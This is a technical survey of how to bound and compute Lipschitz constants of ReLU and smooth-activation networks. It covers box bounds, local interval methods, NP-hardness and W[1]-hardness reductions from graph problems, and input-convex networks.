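The box bound equals the Lipschitz constant if some pattern that attains the maximum occurs throughout a small ball of inputs, since the gradient there has exactly that norm. In a two-layer network, this holds if every pattern occurs, which is guaranteed when the first-layer weight vectors are linearly independent. W_1 x + b_1 then takes every possible value as x varies, so we can choose the sign of each unit's input separately. The same argument covers smooth activations, except that the gradient norm may only approach the box bound without reaching it.

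Linear independence requires at least as many inputs as hidden units. Network A has two of each and satisfies the condition, but Network B cannot satisfy it because it has one input and two hidden units.

Image classifiers with a narrow hidden layer have more inputs than hidden units. Wang and colleagues compared the box bound of their digit classifiers with the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs. Both numbers were 134.76 with 8 hidden units and 175.24 with 16. The true constant lies between the sampled value and the box bound, so the box bound was exact in both cases. The products of the layer norms were about three times as large, at 411.90 and 578.54. Sampling found the maximum because 16 units have only 65,536 activation patterns, fewer than the number of samples. With 256 units, the sampled value was 307 and the best upper bound that Wang and colleagues computed was 425.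 The box bound lies between them. It may well still be exact, since 256 weight vectors of length 784 can be linearly independent. In that case, the whole gap arises because sampling missed the maximum and the relaxation overestimated the box bound.

The box bound is also exact for every two-layer ReLU network whose output weights are all positive, however many units it has. For a given t, the best slopes switch on the units whose inputs increase along t. Far enough in that direction, these units are all on, whatever their biases, and f increases at the rate p(t, u). Network A is also an example of this case.

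A similar result holds for deeper networks when all the weights are nonnegative. Every path then has a nonnegative coefficient, so p is largest when all the slopes and all the t_i are 1. Large positive inputs turn on every unit that depends on the input. Combettes and Pesquet prove that the norm of the matrix product W_K … W_1, without the activations, is a Lipschitz constant for such networks.

Linearly independent rows are not enough beyond two layers. In the last network in the table, each weight matrix is a single nonzero number, so its one row is linearly independent. But the second hidden unit can never turn on, and the box bound is no better than the product of the layer norms.

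### Other norms and other activations

Changing the norm changes only the condition on t. For the l2 norm, the condition is t_1² + … + t_d² ≤ 1. More generally, Latorre and colleagues observe that when q is an even integer, t has l_q norm at most 1 exactly when t_1^q + … + t_d^q ≤ 1, which is a single polynomial inequality. The variables t then range over a ball instead of a box, but the slopes still range over their intervals, and the best slopes are still 0 or 1. If the l1 norm measures input changes, t ranges over the l1 ball, whose corners are the coordinate directions. Since p is linear in t, it is enough to maximise the size of each gradient coordinate separately and keep the largest result.

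For two layers we can eliminate t. Let A be W_1ᵀ with each column multiplied by the matching output weight. The gradient is then Au, and Wang and colleagues write the box bound as the largest dual norm of Au over vectors u of zeros and ones. For Network A in the l2 norm,

‖Au‖² = (u_1 + u_2)² + (u_1 − u_2)² = 2u_1² + 2u_2².

The maximum is 4, so the bound is 2, again the exact constant.

The interval depends on the activation's slopes. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the sigmoid's smaller maximum slope reduces the two-layer bound to a quarter. In a K-layer network, this reduction applies once per hidden layer. GELU and Swish can also have slopes slightly below 0, so each u ranges over an interval [a, b] with a < 0. The maximum is still at a corner, where each slope equals a or b.

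### Smaller intervals for local bounds

The box bound so far is global. It depends only on the weights, so the same bound applies to every test image. Certifying a single image requires a bound only for inputs near it, where many slopes can take only some of their values. Narrowing the intervals for those slopes gives a bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

Suppose x stays within distance ε of an image x_0. The input to a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b then lies between

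w·x_0 + b − ε‖w‖_dual and w·x_0 + b + ε‖w‖_dual.

If both ends are positive, the ReLU unit is on throughout the region and u = 1. If both are negative, it is off throughout and u = 0. Otherwise u can take any value from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues describe this classification as the basis of Fast-Lip, a method by Weng and colleagues. Fast-Lip then bounds each coordinate of the gradient separately, which is quick but gives a looser bound. In Network A with both units undecided, the coordinates u_1 + u_2 and u_1 − u_2 can reach 2 and 1 in absolute value, so the separate bounds add up to 3. The box bound is 2 because it uses the same slopes for both coordinates.

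For later layers we need ranges for the units' outputs. If a ReLU's input lies between l and r, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, r). To get the upper end of the next unit's input, we multiply positive weights by the upper ends of these ranges and negative weights by the lower ends, then add the bias. For the lower end, we multiply positive weights by the lower ends and negative weights by the upper ends, and again add the bias. Latorre and colleagues note that a calculation of this kind takes about as much compute as running the network once. The ranges tend to be too wide in deep networks because each step treats the units as independent.

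*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) obtains the ranges differently. It runs the network on the centre of the region and records each unit's input. It then bounds how far that input can move by multiplying the region's radius by a Lipschitz bound for the part of the network before the unit. The Lipschitz bounds for early layers therefore narrow the slope ranges used to bound later layers.

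For a smooth activation, we need the range of its slope over the unit's input interval. The slope of softplus and ELU (a smoothed ReLU equal to e^t − 1 for negative t) never decreases, so its values at the two ends give the range. The slopes of tanh and the sigmoid peak at zero and fall on both sides, so the smallest slope is at the end farther from zero. The largest is at zero if the interval contains it, and at the nearer end otherwise. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) applies interval propagation to recurrent networks, in which a layer also receives its own earlier output, so the ranges must cover that output too.

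A mistake in the slope range can invalidate the guarantee. Xu and Sivaranjani correctly define the range as the smallest and largest slope on the interval, but their formula for tanh always takes the largest slope from the end nearer zero. For the interval from −1 to 1 this gives 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1, so a bound that uses 0.42 may be too low. For ReLU, they list the range 0 to 1 even for units whose input never changes sign, which keeps the bound valid but can make it looser than necessary.

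Narrower intervals cannot raise the box bound, because they shrink the set over which we maximise. If the region is so small that no ReLU unit changes state within it, all the slopes are constants and the bound equals the gradient norm at x_0, which is the exact local constant. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower intervals cannot worsen their l2 bound either, which is less obvious because that bound comes from a semidefinite program. In their experiments, the bound approached the gradient norm at the centre as the region shrank.

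For inputs from −0.5 to 2 in Network B, the second unit's input, −x − 1, is always negative, so u_2 = 0 and the polynomial reduces to t·u_1. The bound is 1, which is exact. On the interval from −2 to 1, each unit can be on or off, and the bound is 2 again. Splitting this interval at −0.5 gives a bound of 1 on each part, because the first unit is always off in the left part and the second is always off in the right part. Along any segment between two inputs, the bound of 1 holds on each side of −0.5, so it is also valid for the whole interval.

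The narrowed problem has the same form as the original. Latorre and colleagues replace a slope u between l and r by (u − l)/(r − l), which again runs from 0 to 1, so any method for the global problem also handles the local one. If l = r, they replace u by that constant. They computed local bounds for 15 random networks of each kind, with two and three layers, over l-infinity balls of increasing radius. These bounds were clearly below the global ones, which would allow certificates for larger input changes.

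## Why computing or approximating the constant is hard

Narrowing the slope intervals tightens the box bound, but on some networks the bound stays far above the true constant. Three results show that a polynomial-time algorithm cannot be expected to compute the constant, or even come within a known factor of it, on every ReLU network.

All three proofs are reductions. Each gives a polynomial-time method for turning any instance of a problem that complexity theorists already consider hard into a network whose Lipschitz constant gives the answer to that instance. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing the constant would therefore solve the original problem in polynomial time too. This implication is proven, but the claim that the original problem has no polynomial-time algorithm is a conjecture, usually that NP-hard problems have none (P ≠ NP). If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time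 algorithm computes the constant.

### Exact computation with two layers

Scaman and Virmaux start from the problem of maximising

σᵀHσ = (h_1·σ)² + … + (h_n·σ)²

over all vectors σ whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The vectors h_i are given, and the matrix H = h_1h_1ᵀ + … + h_nh_nᵀ has full rank. The function is convex, so its maximum is at a corner of the cube, but there are 2^n corners and the problem is NP-hard.

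The corresponding network has the vectors h_1, …, h_n as the columns of W_1, and all its output weights are 1. By the chain rule, its gradient is (h_1·σ, …, h_n·σ), where σ is the vector of the hidden units' slopes. The squared l2 norm of this gradient is σᵀHσ. Because H has full rank, the rows of W_1 are linearly independent, so every activation pattern occurs at some input. The square of the network's Lipschitz constant therefore equals the maximum of σᵀHσ.

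One example of the construction uses Max-Cut, a classic NP-hard problem that asks for a split of a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Each vertex gets a hidden unit, and each edge gets an input that feeds the units at its two ends with weights 1 and −1. The gradient coordinate for an edge between vertices i and j is then σ_i − σ_j, which is 1 or −1 if exactly one of the two units is on, and 0 otherwise. The squared l2 norm therefore counts the edges between the "on" and "off" groups.

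To make every pattern possible, each vertex also gets its own input, which feeds its unit with a small weight 1/q. If q² is larger than the number of vertices, these extra inputs add less than 1 to the squared norm, so rounding the squared constant down gives the size of the largest cut. For a triangle with q = 2, the norm is largest when two units are on. This pattern cuts two edges and the extra inputs add 2 × 1/4, so the squared constant is 2.5, which rounds down to the largest cut size of 2.

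These networks are convex functions because all their output weights are positive. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove further hardness results for convex networks, as does *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026).

Scaman and Virmaux's argument covers the l2 norm. Froese and colleagues (2026) prove that computing the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network exactly is NP-hard in every l_p norm, including l1 and l-infinity. They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k mutually adjacent vertices, one of each colour. Their network has T = k + k(k − 1)/2 groups of units, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. If such vertices exist, some input makes all T groups positive; otherwise, every input leaves at least one group at zero. An additional input coordinate shifts all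 the others together, and each positive group can contribute 8T to the derivative with respect to that coordinate. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 8T² if the k vertices exist, and they show that it is at most 8T² − 8 if they don't.

For k = 10 these numbers are 24,200 and 24,192, which differ by 0.03%. An algorithm with 1% error could not distinguish them, so this proof does not rule out approximating the constant to within 1%.

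### Independent sets and the approximation factor

With one more layer, little room for approximation remains. Jordan and Dimakis reduce from the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Suppose the graph has n vertices and vertex i has d_i neighbours. Their network has one input x_i per vertex, which is near 1 if the vertex is in the set and near −1 if it is not.

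The first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1 with the function

ψ(z) = max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1,

which equals z inside the range and is flat outside it. The second hidden layer has one unit per vertex, whose input is

I_i(x) = ψ(x_i) − Σ ψ(x_j) − (d_i + 1 − ε),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of vertex i and ε is a small positive number. The output is the sum of max(0, I_i(x))/(d_i + 1) over all vertices. This makes three weight matrices, so the network has three layers.

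A unit is on only if its d_i + 1 clipped terms add up to more than d_i + 1 − ε. No term can exceed 1, so each must be above 1 − ε. This means x_i is close to 1 and all the neighbours' inputs are close to −1. Two adjacent vertices cannot both satisfy this, so the vertices whose units are on always form an independent set.

Each of these units adds at most 1 to the l1 norm of the gradient, because its input depends on d_i + 1 coordinates, each with slope at most 1, and the output weight divides by d_i + 1. The norm is therefore at most the size of the largest independent set.

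The l1 norm of the gradient also reaches that size when the inputs are slightly below 1 on a largest independent set and slightly above −1 everywhere else. All the units in the set are then on, and every clipping function has slope 1. The units' contributions to the gradient cannot cancel, because they are positive for vertices in the set and negative for the rest. The l-infinity Lipschitz constant therefore equals the size of the largest independent set. On a path of three vertices, for example, the two end vertices form the largest set, and the gradient is (1/2, −1, 1/2), with l1 norm 2.

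For the l1 norm, Jordan and Dimakis add one input that feeds every unit in the second hidden layer. They choose its weights so that the derivative with respect to this input is proportional to the number of units that are on.

The size of a graph's maximum independent set is hard to approximate. In a graph with n vertices, the size is between 1 and n, so the answer n is always within a factor of n. For any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a factor of n^(1−c), even though this is only slightly better than n when c is small. The same now holds for the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer network with n inputs.

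Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, in less than exponential time. The hypothesis implies P ≠ NP and may be strictly stronger. Assuming P ≠ NP is enough, because David Zuckerman proved in 2007 that approximating the maximum independent set within a factor of n^(1−c) is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues therefore restate the result for networks as NP-hardness.

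The theorem describes the factor as almost linear in the input dimension, while the surrounding text describes it as almost linear in the encoding size, the number of symbols needed to write the network down. The construction supports the first reading. The network has n inputs, but its second weight matrix has about four nonzero entries per edge of the graph. Graphs with few edges always contain large independent sets, so the hard cases must have close to n² edges. The factor is therefore closer to the square root of the encoding size.

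### Three layers and any factor

The third result removes the factor. It rests on the problem of deciding whether a two-layer network's output ever exceeds zero. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and a "yes" answer is quick to check.

Their reduction starts from a graph whose edges have integer weights, some of them negative. The problem is to decide whether the vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network is

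φ(x) = Σ w_ij (max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i)) = Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j|,

where the sum runs over the edges. If x is 1 on one group of vertices and 0 on the other, φ(x) is the total weight of the edges between them. A positive split therefore gives a positive output.

For the converse, let a threshold move from the smallest coordinate of any x to its largest. At each position, the threshold splits the vertices into those above it and those below it. The edge between i and j crosses the split while the threshold is between x_i and x_j, an interval of length |x_i − x_j|, so φ(x) is the integral of the split's weight over all threshold positions. If no split has positive weight, φ(x) cannot be positive.

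Passing the output through one more ReLU gives the three-layer network F(x) = max(0, φ(x)). If no split is positive, F is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If some split is positive, F is zero at the origin and positive somewhere else, so its constant is positive. An algorithm guaranteed to return a value between L and cL must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, whatever c is, so it would decide whether a positive split exists, which is an NP-complete problem. As Froese and colleagues point out, this rules out polynomial-time approximation within any factor for three-layer networks in every l_p norm, unless P = NP.

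A triangle shows how well a network can hide the fact that it is zero. Let the edge between vertices 1 and 2 have weight 1 and the other two edges weight −1. Then

F(x) = max(0, |x_1 − x_2| − |x_1 − x_3| − |x_3 − x_2|).

This is always zero by the triangle inequality, but its l-infinity box bound is 4. The reason is easy to see with three vertices, but on a large graph, determining whether such a network is always zero can require solving the whole splitting problem.

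Approximation remains hard even when the constant is always positive, so the argument does not depend on the fact that no multiple of zero is positive. To show this, we can add a separate input y and use the network M·F(x) + max(0, y) for a large number M. If F is zero, the l-infinity constant of the new network is 1. Otherwise, some split has weight at least 1, because the weights are integers, so F has a constant of at least 1 and the new network has one of at least M + 1. An algorithm with approximation factor M would still distinguish the two cases.

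Computing the constant remains hard when the inputs are restricted to a small region. The network F has no biases, so F(λx) = λF(x) for every positive λ. Every gradient that occurs anywhere therefore also occurs arbitrarily close to the origin, and the local constant on any ball around the origin, however small, equals the global constant. Adding suitable biases gives the same result around any other point. Froese, Grillo and Skutella use the same scaling to show that verifying an upper limit on the output of a two-layer network is hard on every set of inputs that contains an open set.

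The extra ReLU adds a layer, which the argument needs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella show that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a two-layer network is zero everywhere. Such a network bends only along hyperplanes, one for each unit, so it is enough to check that the bends on each hyperplane cancel and that the remaining linear function is zero. With two hidden layers, the network can also bend along surfaces that are not flat, so this check no longer works.

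### The true constant and the box bound

Wang and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the l-infinity box bound of any two-layer network within a factor of 1.783. This does not contradict these hardness results, which concern approximating the true constant.

In the networks of Jordan and Dimakis, the box bound can be far larger than the true constant. In a complete graph on n ≥ 3 vertices, every two vertices are adjacent, so the largest independent set has one vertex and the true constant is 1. The box bound allows all n units in the second hidden layer to be on at once, although no input turns them all on. If they are all on and all the clipping slopes equal 1, each coordinate of the gradient is 1/n − (n − 1)/n = −(n − 2)/n, and the l1 norm is n − 2. For 100 vertices, even computing the box bound exactly would overestimate the constant by a factor of 98.

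The box bound is also hard to compute exactly. Wang and colleagues prove this with the cut norm of a matrix A, which is the largest absolute sum of the entries in any block formed by choosing some rows and some columns. They append one more row to A, holding the sum of each column, and build a two-layer network whose gradient is the enlarged matrix times the vector u of slopes. The slopes choose the columns. If the chosen columns have row sums r_1, …, r_m, the l1 norm of the gradient is

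|r_1| + … + |r_m| + |r_1 + … + r_m|.

This is twice the total of the positive row sums or twice the absolute value of the total of the negative ones, whichever is larger, so the box bound is twice the cut norm. Approximating the cut norm within some fixed factor slightly above 1 is NP-hard, so approximating the box bound within that factor is too. All the output weights in this network are 1, so the box bound equals the true l-infinity constant. The true constant of two-layer networks is therefore also NP-hard to approximate within the same factor.

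Computing the true constant therefore involves two difficulties, finding out which activation patterns occur and finding the one among them that gives the largest gradient norm. Computing the box bound involves only the second. In the networks of Scaman and Virmaux, every pattern occurs, so the only difficulty is the maximisation.

Two-layer networks in the l1 norm are the opposite case. Each gradient coordinate is a sum with one term per unit, and its absolute value is largest when either all the units with positive terms or all those with negative terms are switched on. The largest such value over all coordinates is the box bound, which can therefore be computed in polynomial time. The true l1 constant is still NP-hard to compute, by the theorem of Froese and colleagues. The difficulty here comes entirely from not knowing which activation patterns occur.

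The box bound and the true constant differ most in difficulty for three-layer networks in the l1 norm. For each input coordinate, the gradient is u_2ᵀBu_1 for some fixed matrix B, so the box bound is the largest of several cut norms. Each cut norm is half the l-infinity box bound of a two-layer network, so the algorithm of Wang and colleagues approximates each one, and therefore the box bound, within a factor of 1.783. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the true constant of these networks within any factor.

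| Networks and norm for input changes | Computing the true constant | Computing the box bound |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, l1 | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Two layers, l2 | NP-hard | NP-hard, but approximable within a constant factor |
| Two layers, l-infinity | NP-hard, even within some factor above 1 | NP-hard, but approximable within a constant factor |
| Three layers, l1 | NP-hard, even within any factor | NP-hard, but approximable within a constant factor |

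These constant factors depend on the special form of the norm-gradient polynomial. Wang and colleagues point out that the maximum independent set problem can itself be written as the maximisation of a polynomial over a cube, so no constant factor is possible for polynomials in general. One such polynomial is

x_1 + … + x_n − Σ x_i x_j,

where the sum runs over the edges and each x_i lies between 0 and 1. At a corner, its value is the number of chosen vertices minus the number of edges between them. Dropping one end of each such edge leaves an independent set at least as large as that value, so the maximum is the size of the largest independent set.

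The independent-set polynomial has degree two, like the norm-gradient polynomial of a two-layer network. But every term in the norm-gradient polynomial contains one coordinate of the direction t and one slope, so replacing t with −t reverses the polynomial's sign. The independent-set polynomial lacks this symmetry. A method that treats the box bound as an arbitrary polynomial problem ignores this structure, and Wang and colleagues criticize the approach of Latorre and colleagues for doing so.

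### Loose bounds and trained networks

These theorems still allow valid upper bounds that are quick to compute, such as the product of the layer norms, which is correct for every network. However, the third result rules out a guarantee that such bounds are tight for every three-layer network. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method that always returns a valid upper bound must return a positive number for some network whose output is zero everywhere.

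It may still be easy to check that a bound is tight for a particular network. For example, an upper bound that is 10% above the largest sampled gradient norm is at most 10% above the true constant, because the sampled norm cannot exceed that constant. The theorems imply only that polynomial-time methods cannot produce upper and lower bounds this close for every network.

To prove that the constant is large, it is enough to give an input where the gradient norm is large, which anyone can check by running backpropagation once. There may be no similarly short proof that the constant is small. Jordan and Dimakis observe that deciding whether the constant is at most a given number is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose "no" answers are quick to check. If every correct upper bound had a short, easily checked proof, then every problem with quickly checkable "no" answers would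 also have quickly checkable "yes" answers, which most complexity theorists doubt. So for some networks, there is probably no short proof of the exact upper bound.

These hardness results may not apply to trained networks. The networks in the proofs encode graph problems in their weights, and there is no particular reason for training to produce anything similar. Jordan and Dimakis themselves computed exact local constants for networks with 60 hidden units that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Such a network has about 10¹⁸ conceivable activation patterns, but their solver took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. Results for networks this small provide little evidence about large ones, but they show that the number of conceivable patterns is a poor guide to running time.

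Adding a little randomness to the weights may not remove the hardness, even though some hard networks are sensitive to small changes. For example, the zero network built from the triangle is no longer zero if we change the weight of one negative edge from −1 to −0.999. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks with independent Gaussian noise added to every weight and bias. It shows that, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time, no verifier can always be correct and run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network. This holds even for two-layer networks with a noise level of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

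The theorem concerns exact verification of a network's outputs, which is related to, but different from, computing the Lipschitz constant. The starting network is also a worst case, and a trained network may be nowhere near one. Still, the theorem implies that hard cases for verification can fill whole neighbourhoods in the space of weights, so the problem does not become easy just because trained weights are never perfectly tuned.

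A more useful measure of difficulty for a given network and region is the number of units that can change state there. If interval bounds show that all but k ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout a polyhedral region, at most 2^k activation patterns remain. A linear program can test whether each pattern occurs on an open set of inputs, and the exact local constant is the largest gradient norm among the patterns that do. Checking every pattern is practical for k = 10 but infeasible for k = 100. In the bias-free networks used for the first and third results, every unit in the first hidden layer changes state at the origin, so shrinking a ball around that point never reduces k.

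## Whether low dimension, shallow depth or convexity helps

The count of 2^k activation patterns is far too pessimistic when a network has few inputs. In a two-layer network with d inputs and n hidden units, each unit switches along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. With 100 hidden units and two inputs, this comes to 5,051 pieces, although there are about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns. Most of the reductions in the previous section need at least one input per vertex of a graph, so they do not show that networks with few inputs are hard.

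### Enumerating the linear regions

Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists the linear regions of a ReLU network one layer at a time. It starts with the whole input space as the only region. For each region, it stores the defining inequalities and the linear formula for the next layer's inputs. Within a region, the input to each unit in the next hidden layer is linear in x, so the unit switches on or off along a hyperplane. The algorithm cuts the region along all these hyperplanes and uses linear programs to discard pieces with no interior. It then updates the formula in each remaining piece according to which units are on. After the last hidden layer, the formula gives the gradient in every region, and the largest dual norm of these gradients is the Lipschitz constant.

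In Network B, max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1), the two units switch at x = 0 and x = −1. The algorithm finds three intervals, with slopes 1, 0 and 1, and returns the correct constant of 1. It never considers the pattern with both units on, which raises the box bound to 2, because no input produces that pattern.

Each hidden layer multiplies the number of regions by at most a constant times n^d. For a network with K layers, the running time is therefore n^((K−1)d) times a polynomial in N, the network's size in bits. This is polynomial if d and K are fixed, but the exponent grows with both. With 100 units in a single hidden layer, the maximum number of regions grows from 5,051 for two inputs to about 19 trillion for ten.

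### Fixed-parameter tractability

An algorithm with running time 2^d · N² would also be exponential in d, but for N = 1,000 and d = 10 it would take about a billion steps, compared with 10³⁰ for N^d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) · N^c, where g can be any function and the exponent c does not depend on d.

W[1]-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm. The standard example is the clique problem, which asks whether a graph with n vertices contains k mutually adjacent ones. Checking every set of k vertices takes about n^k steps, and nobody has found an algorithm that takes g(k) · n^c steps. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for clique and for every other problem in a class called W[1]. To prove that a network problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter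 is the number of inputs, a reduction from clique must build a network whose number of inputs may depend on k but not on the size of the graph.

If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm solves clique in time g(k) · n^o(k), where o(k) stands for anything that grows more slowly than k. The exponent then has to grow in proportion to k, so clique is not fixed-parameter tractable.

### Encoding a clique with few inputs

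Froese and colleagues' reduction from multicoloured clique, the problem of finding k mutually adjacent vertices with one of each colour, needs only k + 1 inputs. The first k inputs, one per colour, select the vertices. The reduction labels the vertices with positive integers so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. For six vertices, the labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 work.

Each colour has a node gadget, a function of that colour's input x that has a narrow spike at the label of every vertex of the colour and is zero elsewhere. The spike at label ω rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/8 and falls back to 0 over the next 1/8. Three ReLU units produce it:

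max(0, 8(x − ω) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − ω)) + max(0, 8(x − ω) − 1).

Each pair of colours has an edge gadget that depends on the sum of the two colours' inputs. It has a spike at ω + ω′ for every edge between a vertex of one colour labelled ω and a vertex of the other labelled ω′. These spikes are twice as wide on each side, so their slopes are 4 and −4.

If two node gadgets are positive, their inputs are within 1/8 of some labels ω and ω′, so the sum of the inputs is within 1/4 of ω + ω′. No other pair of labels has this sum. The edge gadget is therefore positive only if the two selected vertices are adjacent. All T = k + k(k − 1)/2 gadgets can be positive at once only if the graph contains a clique with one vertex of each colour.

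The network sums the gadgets' outputs, so its output reaches T if there is such a clique and is at most T − 1 otherwise. To turn this difference in output into a difference in slope, the reduction adds an input y and replaces every colour's input x with x + Ty, so that changing y shifts all of these inputs at once. A positive node gadget has derivative 8T or −8T with respect to y. A positive edge gadget does too, because its slope is half as large but both of its inputs shift.

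Suppose there is a clique. If y = 0 and each colour's input is 1/16 below the label of its clique vertex, all T gadgets are on the rising side of a spike. The derivative with respect to y is then T · 8T = 8T², so the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². If there is no clique, at most T − 1 gadgets are positive at any input. Each adds at most 8T + 8 to the gradient norm, 8T through y and 8 through the colour inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is at most (T − 1)(8T + 8) = 8T² − 8.

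For three colours, T = 6 and the two values are 288 and 280. The factor T in front of y is large enough to separate them, because a missing gadget lowers the derivative with respect to y by 48 and the colour inputs of the other five gadgets can make up for at most 40 of that.

Computing the constant of a two-layer network is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d, in every l_p norm. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d, so region enumeration is close to the best possible. An algorithm that runs in n^(d/2) time would still be a big improvement, but it is not known whether one exists. The problem remains hard with sparse weights, since each hidden unit in the construction has at most three nonzero incoming weights.

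### More layers

The classes W[2], W[3] and so on lie above W[1], and most complexity theorists believe each is harder than the one before. Froese and colleagues show that computing the constant of a K-layer network is W[K−1]-hard with respect to d. For three or more layers, they encode a logical formula instead of a graph. The k inputs specify which k variables are true, the first hidden layer decodes them, and each later layer evaluates one level of ANDs or ORs. At these depths, no fixed-parameter algorithm can approximate the constant within any factor unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable.

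With enough layers, a single input is already hard. A two-layer network with one input is easy, because its n units switch at no more than n points and we can check the slope between each pair of neighbours. A deep network can have far more pieces than units. The function

max(0, 2x) − 2 · max(0, 2x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. If we feed its output into a second copy, the result rises and falls twice. A chain of m copies has 2^m linear pieces with slopes 2^m and −2^m, so 20 copies, with 40 hidden units between them, have more than a million pieces.

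In *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, Li, Liu and You (2026) match such pieces to the possible truth assignments of a formula. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant of every one-input ReLU network within a factor below 22/21. They study controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every time step, and the same construction shows that these can be hard to analyse even if they depend on a single number.

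Froese and colleagues rule out approximation within any factor for networks with one input. In their construction, the first k hidden layers decode the input as a k-digit number, and each digit specifies one true variable. Extra layers can therefore replace extra inputs, which is why depth and dimension are multiplied in the exponent (K − 1)d. For the related problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever positive, they show that an exponent proportional to K + d is impossible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

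### Convex networks and zonotopes

The spikes in the clique reduction require negative output weights. If all the weights after the first layer are nonnegative, the network is a convex function of its input and cannot have a spike. Such networks, including Network A, are called input-convex. Their minimum is easy to compute, but that alone does not make their Lipschitz constant easy to compute.

Consider a two-layer input-convex network. We can move its output weights into the first layer, so that every output weight is 1. Let w_1, …, w_n be the resulting incoming weight vectors. The gradient at any input is the sum of the vectors w_i whose units are on. It belongs to the set of all sums

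λ_1 w_1 + … + λ_n w_n, with every λ_i between 0 and 1.

This set is a zonotope, and the vectors w_i are its generators. For Network A, which computes max(0, x_1 + x_2) + max(0, x_1 − x_2), the zonotope is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0).

When the biases are zero, the corners of the zonotope are exactly the gradients of the linear regions. Biases do not change the Lipschitz constant of a convex network. Any norm reaches its maximum over the zonotope at a corner, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of any vector in the zonotope. For the l2 norm, this is the length of the longest vector.

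*Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* illustrates this with the generators (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Three units have eight on/off patterns, but the zonotope is a hexagon with six corners. The other two patterns, with only the third unit on or only the first two, both give the vector (1, 1), which lies inside the hexagon. No input produces these two patterns if the biases are zero, but including them does not change the maximum. Convexity therefore removes the need to find out which patterns occur, though the maximisation still has to be solved.

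How hard the maximisation is depends on the norm. Let f_0 be the network with its biases removed. For an input-convex network of any depth, f_0(v) is the largest inner product of v with any of the network's gradients. Taking the largest dual norm of a gradient is therefore the same as maximising f_0 over all v of norm at most 1:

L = max f_0(v) over ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Since f_0 is convex, it attains its maximum over a polytope at a corner. The l1 unit ball has only 2d corners, the coordinate unit vectors and their negatives. The l-infinity unit ball has 2^d corners, the vectors in which each coordinate is 1 or −1.

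For input-convex networks, Froese and colleagues solve one linear program over the gradients for each corner of the unit ball. This takes polynomial time for l1 but requires 2^d linear programs for l-infinity. The l-infinity constant is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d, although it is still NP-hard when d can be large. The optimum of each program is f_0 at that corner, so the bias-free network can be run there instead. For example, Network A outputs 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 0 at the other two corners of the square, so its l-infinity constant is 2.

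### The l2 norm

The l_p ball is round for every p strictly between 1 and infinity, including p = 2, so it has no finite list of corners to check. Whether these cases are fixed-parameter tractable was open until the summer of 2026, when several groups independently showed that they are W[1]-hard.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove this for two-layer input-convex networks in the l2 norm, even if all weights are integers and each hidden unit has at most nine nonzero weights. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* and a paper by Cao, Qi and Wang both cover every rational p between 1 and infinity. In May 2026, language models found the first versions of the former paper's proofs from fairly basic prompts. A pipeline of AI agents produced another proof for the l2 norm, dated July.

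All these proofs use points on a circle, rather than spikes, to make the network select a vertex. In the l2 version of *Parameterized Complexity*, each colour has two inputs, which form a plane, and each vertex of that colour has its own point u on the unit circle. For y on the unit circle, the largest value of |u·y| over these points is 1 only when y is one of the points or its opposite.

A convex network can compute this function because the points and their opposites are the corners of a polygon that is symmetric about the origin. Every such polygon is a zonotope. For two vertices at (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the function is

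½|y_1 + y_2| + ½|y_1 − y_2| = max(|y_1|, |y_2|),

and each absolute value takes two ReLU units with positive output weights.

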